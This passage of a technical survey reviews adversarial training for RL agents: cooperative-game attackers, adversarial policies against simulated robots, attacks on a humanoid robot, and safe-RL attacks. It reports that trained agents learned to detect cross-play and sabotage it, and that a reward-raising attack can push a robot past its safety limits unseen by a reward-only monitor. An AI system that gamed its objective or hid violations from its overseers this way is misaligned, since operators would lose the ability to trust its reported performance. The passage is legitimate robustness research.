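The same method can train a group of agents that play differently from one another, which is useful because a defender can then practise with a variety of partners. In adversarial diversity, an earlier approach, each agent tries to score well with its own copy and badly with the others. For k agents with policies π₁ to π_k, the objective is

$$\sum_i\Big(J(\pi_i,\pi_i)-\frac{\lambda}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}J(\pi_i,\pi_j)\Big),$$

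where λ is the weight on doing badly with the others. The hope is that low scores between agents, called cross-play scores, mean that the agents have found incompatible strategies. However, as *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) explains, agents can learn to recognise when they are in cross-play and sabotage the game. They then have low cross-play scores even if their strategies are nearly the same.

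That paper's method, CoMeDi, makes the two settings harder to tell apart by making each observation equally likely in both. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) tested this in a simple game where agents can sabotage an episode by leaving the playing area. Its own method, which simulates new play from situations in both settings, produced less sabotage than CoMeDi.

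Hiding the partner's identity can't remove all sabotage, though. Lauffer and colleagues give an example in which the players observe nothing before they move:

| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The obvious way to build two different teams is for one to play A and C and the other B and F. Each team then scores 1, or 0 if they swap partners. If one team instead plays A and D and the other B and E, each scores only 0.9, but −1 after a swap. With λ = 0.25, the value Lauffer and colleagues use, each of these teams contributes 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 to the objective, compared with 1 for each team in the obvious pair. Whatever the partner does, D is worse than C and E is worse than F, so the rationality constraint excludes D and E.

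In the experiments, Lauffer and colleagues gave each agent in the group its own manipulator. They compared the result with plain adversarial diversity and CoMeDi in Overcooked's "cramped room":

| Method | Score with own copy | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial diversity with manipulators | 240 | 240 |

The first two methods' agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so that an unfamiliar partner couldn't finish a dish. This made their strategies look very different when judged by cross-play scores. The agents with manipulators worked together perfectly, which suggests that this kitchen has little room for incompatible strategies.

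The researchers also used STORM, a game in which two agents collect red and green coins. When they meet, the game draws one coin from each agent's collection, and both earn 1 if the colours match. The agents trained with manipulators learned to prefer different colours. In cross-play, each began with its usual colour, then responded to the mismatch by collecting some of the other. CoMeDi's agents drove the cross-play reward to zero. When the researchers added a square that cost both agents 0.1 for every step either one stood on it, CoMeDi's agents went there deliberately in cross-play, while the agents trained with manipulators avoided it.

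### Working with new partners

Training a diverse group can also make its members more adaptable, because each agent has to cope with the others' strategies. To test this, Lauffer and colleagues ran adversarial diversity five times with manipulators and five times without, using groups of two. They also trained ten agents by self-play, five of them with a larger bonus for random behaviour. Then they paired agents from separate runs, including runs of different methods, for 1,000 games per pair.

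In a kitchen where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other, the two sets of self-play agents couldn't work together at all. Agents trained with manipulators did nearly perfectly with any partner, but only when they were the cook receiving the ingredients. In two more complicated kitchens, self-play agents from separate runs scored very poorly together, while agents trained with manipulators did much better. The advantage was smaller in simplified versions of Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Lauffer and colleagues describe their method as comparable to or better than the alternatives in Hanabi.

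Agents from different runs of the same method may score well together because they have learned to adapt to their partners, or because all the runs settled on the same strategy. Lauffer and colleagues think the second happened to the self-play agents with the larger randomness bonus. Scores with agents from other methods are therefore better evidence that an agent can adapt.

It is also unclear how much the rationality constraint contributed, because the agents with manipulators got some practice at cooperating with the rest of their group, whereas plain adversarial diversity only penalises such cooperation. Lauffer and colleagues found that more of this practice made agents more robust but less diverse.

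Independent comparisons don't yet settle how well rational policy gradient works. *JaxAHT* (2026) compared ways of training agents for unfamiliar partners, giving each the same computing budget and tuning each separately, and found that no algorithm was consistently best. It included CoMeDi and a method that generates partners with high regret, but not rational policy gradient.

### Finding flaws in trained agents

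A rational attacker can also test a finished agent. Lauffer and colleagues used self-play to train an agent in the cramped room, where it scored 240 with a copy of itself. A plain attacker brought the score to zero by blocking the plate dispenser. The rational attacker instead walked counterclockwise. The trained agent had learned to expect clockwise movement, so the two got in each other's way and scored 4.6. An ordinary partner could expose this flaw by accident. However, the search is unreliable. In an earlier version of the paper, Lauffer and colleagues reported that it found a weakness in only two of five runs.

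They did a broader test in a version of STORM where agents can't see their partner's position. One rational attacker minimised the defender's score and another maximised its regret. The table gives the defender's average reward, for defenders trained in several ways:

| Defender's training | Against lowest-score attacker | Against highest-regret attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.96 | 0.16 |
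| Adversarial diversity with manipulators | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Plain adversarial training | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with a manipulator | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| PAIRED with a manipulator | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Every defender also scored zero against a plain attacker, which just collected no coins. Such a test can't distinguish good defenders from bad ones.

Adding a manipulator to adversarial training and to PAIRED made the defender much better in both cases, without changing the hostile goal. This is fairly direct evidence that preventing sabotage helps, although partner-play regularisation was added at the same time. Adversarial diversity with manipulators, the researchers' main method for training robust agents, did only slightly better than self-play against the regret attacker.

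In the self-play results, the attacker that was supposed to find the lowest score any rational partner could cause got the defender down only to 0.96. The regret attacker found a rational way to hold the defender to 0.16, so the search for the lowest score can miss it by a wide margin.

### Cost and gaps in the constraint

Adversarial diversity roughly doubles training time because it doubles the number of agents. Adding manipulators makes training about three times slower again. Estimates of the second derivatives are also noisy, so training needs large batches of games. Lauffer and colleagues avoided PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, because they thought its limits on each update might interfere with these derivatives. Most of their networks were small, with two layers of 64 units.

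The method does not guarantee a rational attacker, because the attacker only takes learning steps towards a best response and may stop short of one. *JaxAHT* found that training an agent from scratch against a single partner often underestimates the reward that a best response could earn.

Even a perfect solution could permit some sabotage. Suppose a partner in STORM never collects a coin. The reward is then zero whatever the other agent does, so every policy is a best response to that partner, including one that collects no coins. The constraint also doesn't restrict the attacker's behavior in situations that never arise with μ′. In a longer game, an attacker could cooperate with partners who first give some signal and block everyone else. That policy can be a best response to a partner who always gives the signal. In practice, these solutions are harder to learn because the attacker learns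 nothing from a manipulator that earns no reward, and partner-play rewards cooperation with the real defender.

In other cases the constraint excludes too much. Lauffer and colleagues describe a game in which both players receive these rewards:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

E is always the attacker's best choice, so a rational attacker plays it every time and the defender gets 1 from either row. The defender might settle on A. If it later met a broken partner that was stuck on D, it would get nothing. An unconstrained attacker would use C and D, and the defender's minimax strategy against it is to play A and B equally often, which guarantees 0.45. (In the researchers' experiment, the unconstrained attacker kept switching between C and D instead of settling.)

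Training against a rational attacker therefore prepares the defender for competent partners with unfamiliar habits. A designer who also expects faulty or malicious partners has to train or test for them separately, at least where the defender could still improve the outcome.

### Strategic risk aversion

Another way to discourage sabotage is to charge the adversary for behaving differently from the real partner. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, give agent i the objective

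$$U_i^{\tau}(x_i,x_{-i})=\min_p\Big[U_i(x_i,p)+\frac1\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p,x_{-i})\Big],$$

where x_i is the agent's strategy, x_{−i} is the real partner's strategy, p is the adversary's and U_i is the agent's expected reward. The KL divergence measures how far p is from the partner's strategy. It is zero when they are the same and infinite if the adversary uses an action that the partner never takes. When τ is close to zero, any departure is very expensive and the agent in effect trains with its real partner. As τ grows, the adversary approaches an unrestricted attacker.

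The adversary's best strategy multiplies the partner's probability of each action b by e^(−τu(b)), where u(b) is the agent's reward, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Take the first game in this section, and suppose the agent always plays A while its partner plays C 90% of the time, D 9% and E 1%:

| τ | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
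| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 10 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

Sabotage is discouraged here but not forbidden, and with a large enough τ the adversary mostly sabotages. Qu and colleagues also reward agents for acting somewhat randomly, so a partner rarely rules out any action completely.

In a one-shot game with a fixed partner, the KL penalty depends only on the adversary's own policy, so the game is still equivalent to a zero-sum one. This isn't generally true of longer games. Qu and colleagues' training algorithm, SRPO, leaves the penalty out of the agent's reward, so the agent's and adversary's training rewards don't sum to zero.

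Qu and colleagues are mainly interested in games where players share a reward but pay for their own effort. In one example, two robots push an object towards a target at distance 1. Each loses half the square of the remaining distance, plus half the square of its own force. Without risk aversion, each robot pushes with an average force of 1/3, so the total is only 2/3. With a randomness weight of 1, the average force at equilibrium is

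$$\frac{1}{3-\tau/2},$$

which is 0.4 at τ = 1 and approaches 0.5 as τ approaches 2. Apart from a constant due to randomness, each robot's payoff improves from −0.111 at τ = 0 to −0.1 at τ = 1, then falls towards −0.125 as the robots work too hard. The researchers prove that the shared reward rises with τ in a wider class of such games, up to a limit on τ.

Enough risk aversion also provably removes free-riding in symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions. If the risk-aversion parameter τ is above C/δ², where C depends on the game and the amount of randomness, no equilibrium has a gap of more than δ between the players' effort costs. A free-rider depends on its partner's work, so the worst nearby change in the partner's behavior is to stop working. Preparing for that change gives the free-rider a reason to contribute.

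The experiments compare SRPO with independent PPO, in which each agent trains with its real partner and no adversary. Both methods used the same number of interactions with the environment. In a small kitchen game where every move reduced the score by 0.2 points, all 30 runs of independent PPO ended with one agent letting the other do the work. Free-riders from different runs did badly when paired. With SRPO, both agents worked, scored more and did as well with new partners as with their training partners. In a game where two agents chase a third, SRPO lowered the training score slightly but did much better with new partners and against a new runner. In a simulated warehouse, robots trained with SRPO in groups of four also coped better when the group grew to ten.

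Qu and colleagues then trained pairs of small language models to debate maths problems over three rounds. When they paired models of different sizes, SRPO raised the share of problems that both models got right by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points. The largest gain was from 71.0% to 84.8%. Each model had only one training run per method, so the reported error ranges don't cover variation between training runs.

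SRPO needs no second derivatives. It takes about twice as long to train as independent PPO, though sharing one adversary among interchangeable agents can remove much of the extra time. For two-player games written as payoff tables, a simplified version provably converges to the equilibrium when the reward for randomness is large enough.

This evidence supports training with a restrained adversary over training with none. It is weaker evidence for the restraint itself, since the researchers did not include a separate unrestricted adversary as a baseline. SRPO beat independent PPO across a wide range of τ, but the values they chose for the main experiments ran from 0.01 in Hanabi to 20 in the warehouse. They also didn't compare SRPO with rational policy gradient.

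The two designs prepare an agent for different partners. SRPO's adversary can stop working or make mistakes that no rational partner would make, as long as the real partner sometimes does something similar. But if the real partner almost always walks clockwise, SRPO penalizes the adversary for walking counterclockwise. Rational policy gradient has no such penalty, so its adversary can adopt a completely different habit if that habit would work well with some partner.

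## Robots and game agents: an attacker with its own reward and a limited budget

In a cooperative game, an attacker can ruin the score without exposing any weakness in the defender. In a contest such as wrestling, beating the defender is a legitimate aim, and the rules already reward it. But an attacker trained on that reward can still miss ways to hurt the defender, because many contests have outcomes that are good or bad for both players.

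### Attacks on trained players

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 million time steps or more. In one contest, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The frozen runner was in effect part of the environment, so the blocker had an ordinary one-player learning problem. At the end of each game, the blocker received a positive reward for a win and a negative reward for a loss or a draw.

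The new blocker won 86% of its games, while the ordinary blocker had won 47%. The new blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without touching it. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the attack depended on the runner seeing the blocker. Self-play had also not reached a Nash equilibrium, since a different blocker did better against the same runner.

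Training the runner further against the new blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner that trained only against this blocker no longer played well against the ordinary one, but training against both largely prevented that. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners. These attackers won at least as often as the first one had, this time by tripping the runner.

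### When the players' rewards don't cancel

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, argue that this kind of attack depends on the game being zero-sum. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, an attacker that maximises its own reward also does the most harm. Most contests aren't zero-sum, because designers often give both players the same reward for a draw and add intermediate rewards to help learning. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a player can earn reward by collecting resources, which has little effect on the opponent.

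Guo and colleagues therefore train the attacker to raise its own expected return, V_A, while lowering the defender's, V_D:

$$\max_\nu\ \big[V_A(\mu,\nu)-V_D(\mu,\nu)\big]$$

where ν is the attacker's policy and μ is the frozen defender's. Suppose a win is worth 1, and a loss or a draw costs the player 1. The table shows how three possible attackers would score each outcome:

| Outcome for the attacker | Own reward | Negative of the defender's reward | Value difference |
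|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Draw | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Suppose the attacker can either fight, winning 30% of games and losing the rest, or stall, drawing 90% and losing 10%. An attacker that maximizes its own reward fights, because fighting averages −0.4 and stalling −1. An attacker that maximizes the value difference stalls, because stalling averages −0.2 and fighting −0.8. Stalling harms the defender more, since the defender wins only 10% of games against it, compared with 70% against fighting.

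A zero-sum attacker, trained on the negative of the defender's reward, would also stall. The value difference lies halfway between that attacker's objective and the objective of an attacker that considers only its own reward. The method of Guo and colleagues therefore brings the attacker's training reward closer to the exact opposite of the defender's, although they present it as a way to relax the zero-sum assumption. They acknowledge that in a strictly zero-sum game their objective is equivalent to the older one, because it only doubles the attacker's reward.

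Guo and colleagues train the attacker with two neural networks, one to predict each player's return. The attacker shifts towards actions that do better than expected for itself and worse than expected for the defender. They also designed an update rule intended to keep the difference between the attacker's and defender's expected returns from falling between updates. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) later proved in *Imitating Opponent to Win* that when the defender is frozen, maximising this difference is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r_A − r_D at each step, so a standard algorithm such as PPO can do it.

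### Results by game

The table gives the share of games that the attacker won outright. The first two columns of results are from Guo and colleagues and the last two from Bui and colleagues, who compared the same two attacks but didn't test StarCraft II. In Kick and Defend, one robot takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal. In the sumo games, two-legged "humans" or four-legged "ants" try to knock each other down.

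| Game | Own reward (Guo) | Value difference (Guo) | Own reward (Bui) | Value difference (Bui) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 55% | 86% | 48% | 80% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52% | 74% | 56% | 68% |
| Sumo Humans | 35% | 47% | 22% | 36% |
| Sumo Ants | 9% | 14% | 10% | 2% |
| StarCraft II | 36% | 98% | – | – |

The gain was largest in StarCraft II, where a player's own reward is least related to its opponent's. Hiding the attacker from the defender there cut the own-reward attacker's win rate to 2%, but the value-difference attacker still won 76% of games, so it didn't rely mainly on its appearance to confuse the defender.

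In Sumo Ants, a player that falls without having touched its opponent gets a draw, so the value-difference attacker learned to throw itself to the ground. In Bui and colleagues' tests, its wins were down from 10% to 2%, but its wins and draws together were up from 41% to 81%. Because the attacker exploited a loophole in the rules, these results are weak evidence of how well the defender wrestles.

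These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the objective, because the value-difference attacker also had a different update rule and could see the defender's reward at every step, which the older attack doesn't need. The attacker's information can matter as much as its objective. Bui and colleagues kept the value-difference objective and added a network that learns to predict the defender's next action. This raised the attacker's win rate in Sumo Humans from 36% to 73%, a bigger improvement than changing the objective had brought, but it didn't help in You Shall Not Pass.

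### Retraining the defender

A stronger attack is useful for adversarial training only if it produces a stronger defender. Guo and colleagues retrained each defender on a mix of games against an attacker and games against an ordinary opponent. They then tested it against both attackers. The figures are the share of games the defender won or drew:

| Game | Trained on own-reward attacker, tested on own-reward | Trained on own-reward attacker, tested on value-difference | Trained on value-difference attacker, tested on own-reward | Trained on value-difference attacker, tested on value-difference |
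|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 73% | 35% | 66% | 68% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 91% | 86% | 94% | 93% |
| Sumo Humans | 80% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
| Sumo Ants | 93% | 91% | 91% | 98% |
| StarCraft II | 87% | 4% | 99% | 89% |

The two middle columns are the most informative because they show the defender facing an attacker it didn't train against. Defenders trained against the value-difference attacker also did well against the other attacker. Those trained against the other attacker did well against the value-difference attacker in some games, but in StarCraft II they survived only 4% of games. This is fairly good evidence that including the defender's losses in the attacker's reward helped the defender too, though the comparison involves the same differences in update rule and information as before.

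Both attackers in the table were trained before the defenders were retrained, and Gleave and colleagues' experience suggests that new attackers would do better. Bui and colleagues tested retrained defenders against their own, stronger attacker. Defenders retrained by either older method won fewer than 60% of their games against it in the two contests other than sumo.

The two groups also report different side effects from retraining. Guo and colleagues found that it lowered the defender's win rate against ordinary opponents by at most one percentage point, and in StarCraft II raised it from 46% to 83%. Bui and colleagues found larger drops. In Sumo Humans, the defender beat the ordinary opponent 93% of the time before retraining, 79% after retraining against the value-difference attacker, and 76% after retraining against the own-reward attacker.

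### An attacker for a humanoid robot

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) apply the value-difference objective to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in *Keep on Going*, a later version of their study of "critical" attacks. They train two kinds of defender. One walks over rough ground using a height map from a laser scanner, and the other copies recorded human movements, including dances.

The attacker can falsify sensor readings and the height map, alter the robot's commands and change the strength of its joints. Each change is small. Joint torques, for instance, can vary by at most 5%. The attacker's own reward covers only falling and instability:

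$$R_A=\mathbf 1\{\text{fall}\}+0.5\,(\theta_r^2+\theta_p^2)+0.1\,(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2)+0.5\,v_z^2$$

Here θ_r and θ_p are the torso's sideways and forward tilt, ω_x and ω_y are the rates at which it tips, and v_z is its vertical speed. The attacker maximises its expected return minus the defender's, as in Guo and colleagues' method. A game's rules can supply the opponent's reward, but a robot on a staircase has no opponent, so the researchers had to invent R_A. They could also have used the negative of the walking reward.

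In the walking task, R_A may change the attacker's incentives less than one would expect, because the robot's own reward already penalises much the same things. The table compares what each half of the value difference contributes, using the weights Zhang and colleagues list:

| What the attacker gains from | From its own reward | From lowering the robot's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt, squared | 0.5 | about 20 |
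| Speed of tipping, squared | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Vertical speed, squared | 0.5 | 2 |
| A fall | 1, once | up to 3.5 for every step the robot would have walked |

The 3.5 is the most a robot can earn per step, before penalties, for following its commanded speed and direction and staying up. A purely zero-sum attacker would therefore already have a strong incentive to topple a robot that walks well. With these weights, it would keep the robot on its feet only if penalties outweighed everything the robot earned, though Shi and colleagues' zero-sum attacker did keep its robot on its feet. Rescaling the rewards during training could change the balance, so this comparison can't replace an experiment.

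### Paying for each attack

The attacker must also decide when to act. Let b_t be 1 if it disturbs the robot at step t and 0 if it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues start from a hard budget of N attacks per episode:

$$\max\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_t b_t\le N$$

where R stands for whatever the attacker is trying to achieve. They then replace the limit with a price λ for each attack:

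$$\max\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \big(R(s_t,a_t)-\lambda b_t\big)\Big]$$

They call λ a Lagrange multiplier, but it stays fixed during training, usually at 0.1, so training doesn't enforce a particular number of attacks. The attacker attacks whenever the expected gain is more than 0.1. If a disturbance is worth 0.02 on flat ground and 0.5 at the foot of a staircase, it attacks only at the staircase. Ma and colleagues' bonus had a similar effect with a simulated car, although it rewarded weaker disturbances instead of fewer.

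Training starts with a robot that can already walk or copy movements. It then alternates between the robot and the attacker, as in RARL, updating each 100 times before switching. Only the robot's policy runs on the real machine.

The trained attacker learned to time its attacks. It attacked more often on difficult ground than on flat ground, and more often during dances than simple walking. In one example, it left the robot alone until the robot was about to climb stairs, then made it fall with a few disturbances.

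### Results in simulation and on the real robot

Most of Zhang and colleagues' results compare the selective attacker with domain randomisation, which trains the robot under random disturbances of the same kinds and sizes. This tests whether a learned attacker is better than chance. The table shows how often the robots completed their tasks in simulation:

| Disturbances during the test | Trained without disturbances | Trained with random disturbances | Trained with the selective attacker |
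|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Selective attacker | 0% | 0% | 95.7% |

Random training gave no protection against the attacker. The 95.7% is weaker evidence of robustness if the robot had already faced that attacker in training, because resistance to a familiar opponent can disappear against a new one.

The attacker-trained robot also walked more accurately when nothing disturbed it, with an average speed error of 0.19 metres per second, compared with 0.25 for the robot trained with random disturbances. An earlier version of the paper reported a much smaller gap, 0.195 compared with 0.206.

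The same comparison on the real G1 gave these success rates:

| Ground | Random disturbances | Selective attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 82% | 95% |

The average rises from 65% to 90%, a relative gain of 38%, which the abstract gives as 40%. Zhang and colleagues ran 50 trials on each type of ground, but some of the figures, such as 47%, can't come from 50 pass-or-fail trials, so they must have scored or averaged the trials in some other way. In a separate test, the robot trained with random disturbances lost its balance 65 seconds into a two-minute dance. The one trained against the attacker finished it, with joint errors 32% smaller.

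### Attacking at every step

Two experiments in simulation vary the budget. In one, Zhang and colleagues compared the selective attacker with a persistent attacker that disturbs the robot at every step. As they define them, the two attackers have the same reward except for the penalty for attacking. They trained walking robots against each, with disturbance limits of one to four times the usual size.

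Both attackers made the robot more robust than random disturbances did. But as the limits rose, robots trained against the persistent attacker lost more of their reward. With no disturbances, they also did worse than robots trained on random ones. Zhang and colleagues think this happens because constant attacks push the robot into unusual states, so it gets little practice at normal walking and becomes too cautious.

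The other experiment varied the penalty for each attack from 0.001 to 10 in the movement-copying task. The number of attacks fell steadily as the penalty rose. The robot's performance improved until the penalty reached about 0.1 and then declined, because the attacker had become too inactive for the robot to learn much from it, so the penalty needs tuning.

Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, found a similar trade-off in a zero-sum game. Their attacker controls a share of a simulated robot's command. With a share of 20%, some robots did much worse in their training environment than with a share of 1%, though most coped better when the researchers changed properties such as body mass. To address this, Liu and colleagues adjust the share during training without changing the attacker's reward. Robots trained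 this way did better than an ordinary learner when conditions changed. An attacker's strength can thus make a learner too cautious, and researchers can limit that strength without using a non-zero-sum reward.

### Are zero-sum attackers too weak?

Zhang and colleagues left the zero-sum game because they worried, carrying over a concern from image classifiers, that its attackers are too weak. They trained robots in four ways: with no disturbances, with random disturbances, with the persistent attacker, and with the selective attacker. None of these runs used a zero-sum reward, so they don't show what the attacker's separate reward contributed.

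Their measurements mostly suggest the opposite. They describe the persistent attacker as the stronger of the two, and training against it produced the worse robots. A weak attacker was also a problem when the penalty for attacking was too high, but the penalty caused that weakness, not a zero-sum reward.

The training method comes from Guo and colleagues, but their work doesn't support the claim either. Their older attack did badly in games that weren't zero-sum because it didn't account for the defender's reward. An attacker trained on the exact negative of the robot's reward can't fail for that reason.

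Testing the claim would require another attacker whose reward replaces the value difference with the negative of the robot's reward and keeps the penalty of 0.1 per attack. Because of the penalty, the two rewards still wouldn't sum to zero, but the comparison would isolate the effect of R_A. A strictly zero-sum version could drop the penalty and instead limit the attacker to a fixed number of attacks per episode, as in Zhang and colleagues' original hard budget.

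## Safe reinforcement learning: separate attacks on reward and on safety limits

In safe reinforcement learning, the defender maximises its return while keeping an expected safety cost below a set limit. For example, a driving system might earn reward for speed and incur a cost whenever it leaves its lane. An attacker can try to slow the car or to make it leave its lane. These aims can require opposite attacks, because making the car drive faster is an easy way to make it leave its lane.

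### Tempting the defender over the limit

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studies attackers that falsify a robot's sensor readings. At each step, the attacker replaces the true state with a false one within a distance ε, and the robot acts on the false state. Most earlier attackers of this kind try to lower the reward. This can make the robot safer, because a robot that slows down or hesitates tends to stay away from its safety limits. One standard attacker, which picks the false reading that changes the robot's action the most, lowered the reward but hardly raised the safety cost. In one task, it led to a lower safety cost than random noise did.

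Liu and colleagues designed two others. Write J for the defender's return, J_C for its safety cost, and μ and ν for the policies of the defender and the attacker. The attackers are

$$\nu_{\text{cost}}=\arg\max_\nu J_C(\mu,\nu),\qquad \nu_{\text{reward}}=\arg\max_\nu J(\mu,\nu).$$

The maximum-reward attacker tries to raise the same return that the defender does, but it can do so by making the defender break the safety limit. A tempting policy earns more than the best policy that respects the limit, so it must break the limit. So if false readings make a robot that follows the best permitted policy earn more than before, the robot has crossed the limit, and an operator who watches only the reward would notice nothing wrong.

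An optimal robot also has no safety margin. Suppose the limit on average cost is 10, and a robot earns 100 at a cost of 5, while a reckless policy earns 200 at a cost of 30. If the robot used the reckless policy on 20% of runs, its average cost would be exactly 10 and its average reward would rise to 120, so its original policy wasn't optimal. Liu and colleagues prove that whenever a tempting policy exists, the best permitted policy has an average cost exactly at the limit, provided the defender can choose at random between policies at the start of a run.

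The experiments tested the attackers on simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants". In one task the robot runs between two boundaries under a speed limit, and in the other it earns reward for circling but must stay inside a region smaller than the circle. Robots trained with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier rarely broke their limits when nothing disturbed them. Under either attacker, the running car's cost rose from 0.2 to 184, while its reward rose from 561 to 625. The maximum-reward attacker caused clearly more cost than the maximum-cost attacker in three of the six tasks, about the same in two and slightly less in one.

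An exact maximum-cost attacker would always cause at least as much cost as any other attacker, but these attackers are approximations. Each chooses its false readings using learned estimates of the robot's future cost or reward, and a robot that almost never breaks its limit provides few examples for learning to estimate cost. That may be why the maximum-reward attack worked better. The maximum-reward attacker also fell short of its aim with the circling car, whose reward dropped from 447 to 296 when the attack was meant to raise it, so the attack wouldn't always go unnoticed.

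For adversarial training, Liu and colleagues applied the same Lagrangian method to runs under attack, and gradually widened the range of false readings so that the robots wouldn't become overly cautious early on. In the table, "cost" is the higher of the costs under the two attackers, and "reward" is the reward without an attack.

| Task | No attacker: reward | No attacker: cost | Trained on maximum cost: reward | Trained on maximum cost: cost | Trained on maximum reward: reward | Trained on maximum reward: cost |
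|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 561 | 184 | 506 | 0.0 | 498 | 0.0 |
| Drone, running | 346 | 79 | 263 | 13.5 | 226 | 6.6 |
| Ant, running | 703 | 121 | 615 | 5.3 | 596 | 1.6 |
| Car, circling | 447 | 89 | 270 | 9.0 | 275 | 2.2 |
| Drone, circling | 707 | 24 | 310 | 11.2 | 358 | 6.8 |
| Ant, circling | 187 | 81 | 122 | 9.0 | 123 | 5.7 |

Both kinds of training removed most of the danger, and training on the maximum-reward attacker led to a lower safety cost in five of the six tasks. In theory, training on the maximum-cost attacker should work better, because a robot that stays within its safety limit against an exact maximum-cost attacker is safe against every false reading of that size. Staying within the limit against the maximum-reward attacker doesn't guarantee this. The loss of normal reward ranged from about 10% for the running car to about half for the circling drone.

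A milder defence penalises a robot for reacting to small changes in its sensor readings. This helps in ordinary reinforcement learning, but a running ant trained this way still had a cost of 123 under the maximum-reward attack, no better than an undefended ant.

None of the robots trained against a single attacker that opposed the defender's whole training objective, which combines reward and safety. That would be the natural zero-sum attacker, so these results can't show whether two specialised attackers are better than a general one.

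### Why one combined attacker can miss a violation

There is a theoretical reason to doubt the general attacker. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, describe safety by a score J_U that has to stay at or above a level b whatever the attacker does:

$$\max_\mu\min_\nu J(\mu,\nu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_\nu J_U(\mu,\nu)\ge b.$$

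The formula contains two separate minimisations, and the attacker that is worst for reward need not be the one that is worst for safety. Suppose a robot needs a safety score of at least 50 and could meet either of two attackers:

| Attacker | Reward | Safety score | Reward + safety | Reward + 2 × safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows the robot down | 20 | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Lures it towards an edge | 100 | 40 | 140 | 180 |

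The robot's worst reward is 20 and its worst safety score is 40, so it breaks the limit. Now replace the two with a single attacker that minimises reward plus λ times safety. When λ is below 1.6, it slows the robot down. The safety score is then 90 and the robot looks safe. When λ is above 1.6, it lures the robot towards the edge and exposes the violation, but the robot's reward then looks like 100, although an attacker could cut it to 20. In general,

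$$\min_\nu\,\big(J+\lambda J_U\big)\ \ge\ \min_\nu J+\lambda\min_\nu J_U,$$

so the combined attacker is never harsher than the two specialists together, and is often milder. With λ = 1, the left side is 110 and the right side is 60.

The usual training rule can make this worse, because it lowers λ while the limit appears to be met. If λ starts at 1 in the example, the attacker slows the robot, the safety score stays well within the limit, and λ drops towards zero. The attacker then gains even less by trying the edge, so the violation never comes up in training.

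Without an attacker, the Lagrangian method rests on a property called strong duality. As long as some policy meets the limit with room to spare, the weighted problem with the right λ has the same best return as the constrained one. Ganguly and colleagues point out that this breaks down when the two minimisations can't be merged into one. They replace the weighted sum with a penalty that applies only below the limit:

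$$\max_\mu\min_\nu\Big[J(\mu,\nu)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ b-J_U(\mu,\nu)\big)\Big]$$

where λ stays fixed at a high value. With λ = 10, the slowing attacker leaves the robot 20 points and the luring one leaves it 100 − 10 × 10 = 0, so the attacker lures. Once the robot has learned to keep a safety score of 50 near the edge, the penalty disappears and the attacker does better by slowing it down. A weighted sum with λ = 10 would also begin with the edge, but it would still favour the edge after the robot had become safe, and the robot would get no practice at being slowed down.

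Small violations can still go unpunished. If the robot fell short by only 5 points near the edge, the luring attack would leave it with 100 − 50 = 50, so the attacker would slow it down instead. In this example, the same is true of any shortfall below 80/λ.

The repaired game is zero-sum, since the attacker minimises exactly what the defender maximises. The problem with the weighted sum was therefore how it combined reward and safety, not that the game was zero-sum.

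The full method, RHC-UCRL, also learns a model of how the world responds to both players and tracks where that model is uncertain. In each episode, it picks the defender's policy using the most favourable predictions that fit the data so far and the attacker's policy using the least favourable ones. It then improves the model with data from a run in the real environment. Ganguly and colleagues prove that the defender's total shortfall from the best worst-case performance and its total violation of the limit grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so their averages per episode approach zero. The proof assumes smooth dynamics and policies, reliable estimates of the model's uncertainty, and dynamics that are not too hard to learn. The bounds grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The violation bound covers only the attacker that the algorithm picked in each episode, not every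 attacker it could have picked.

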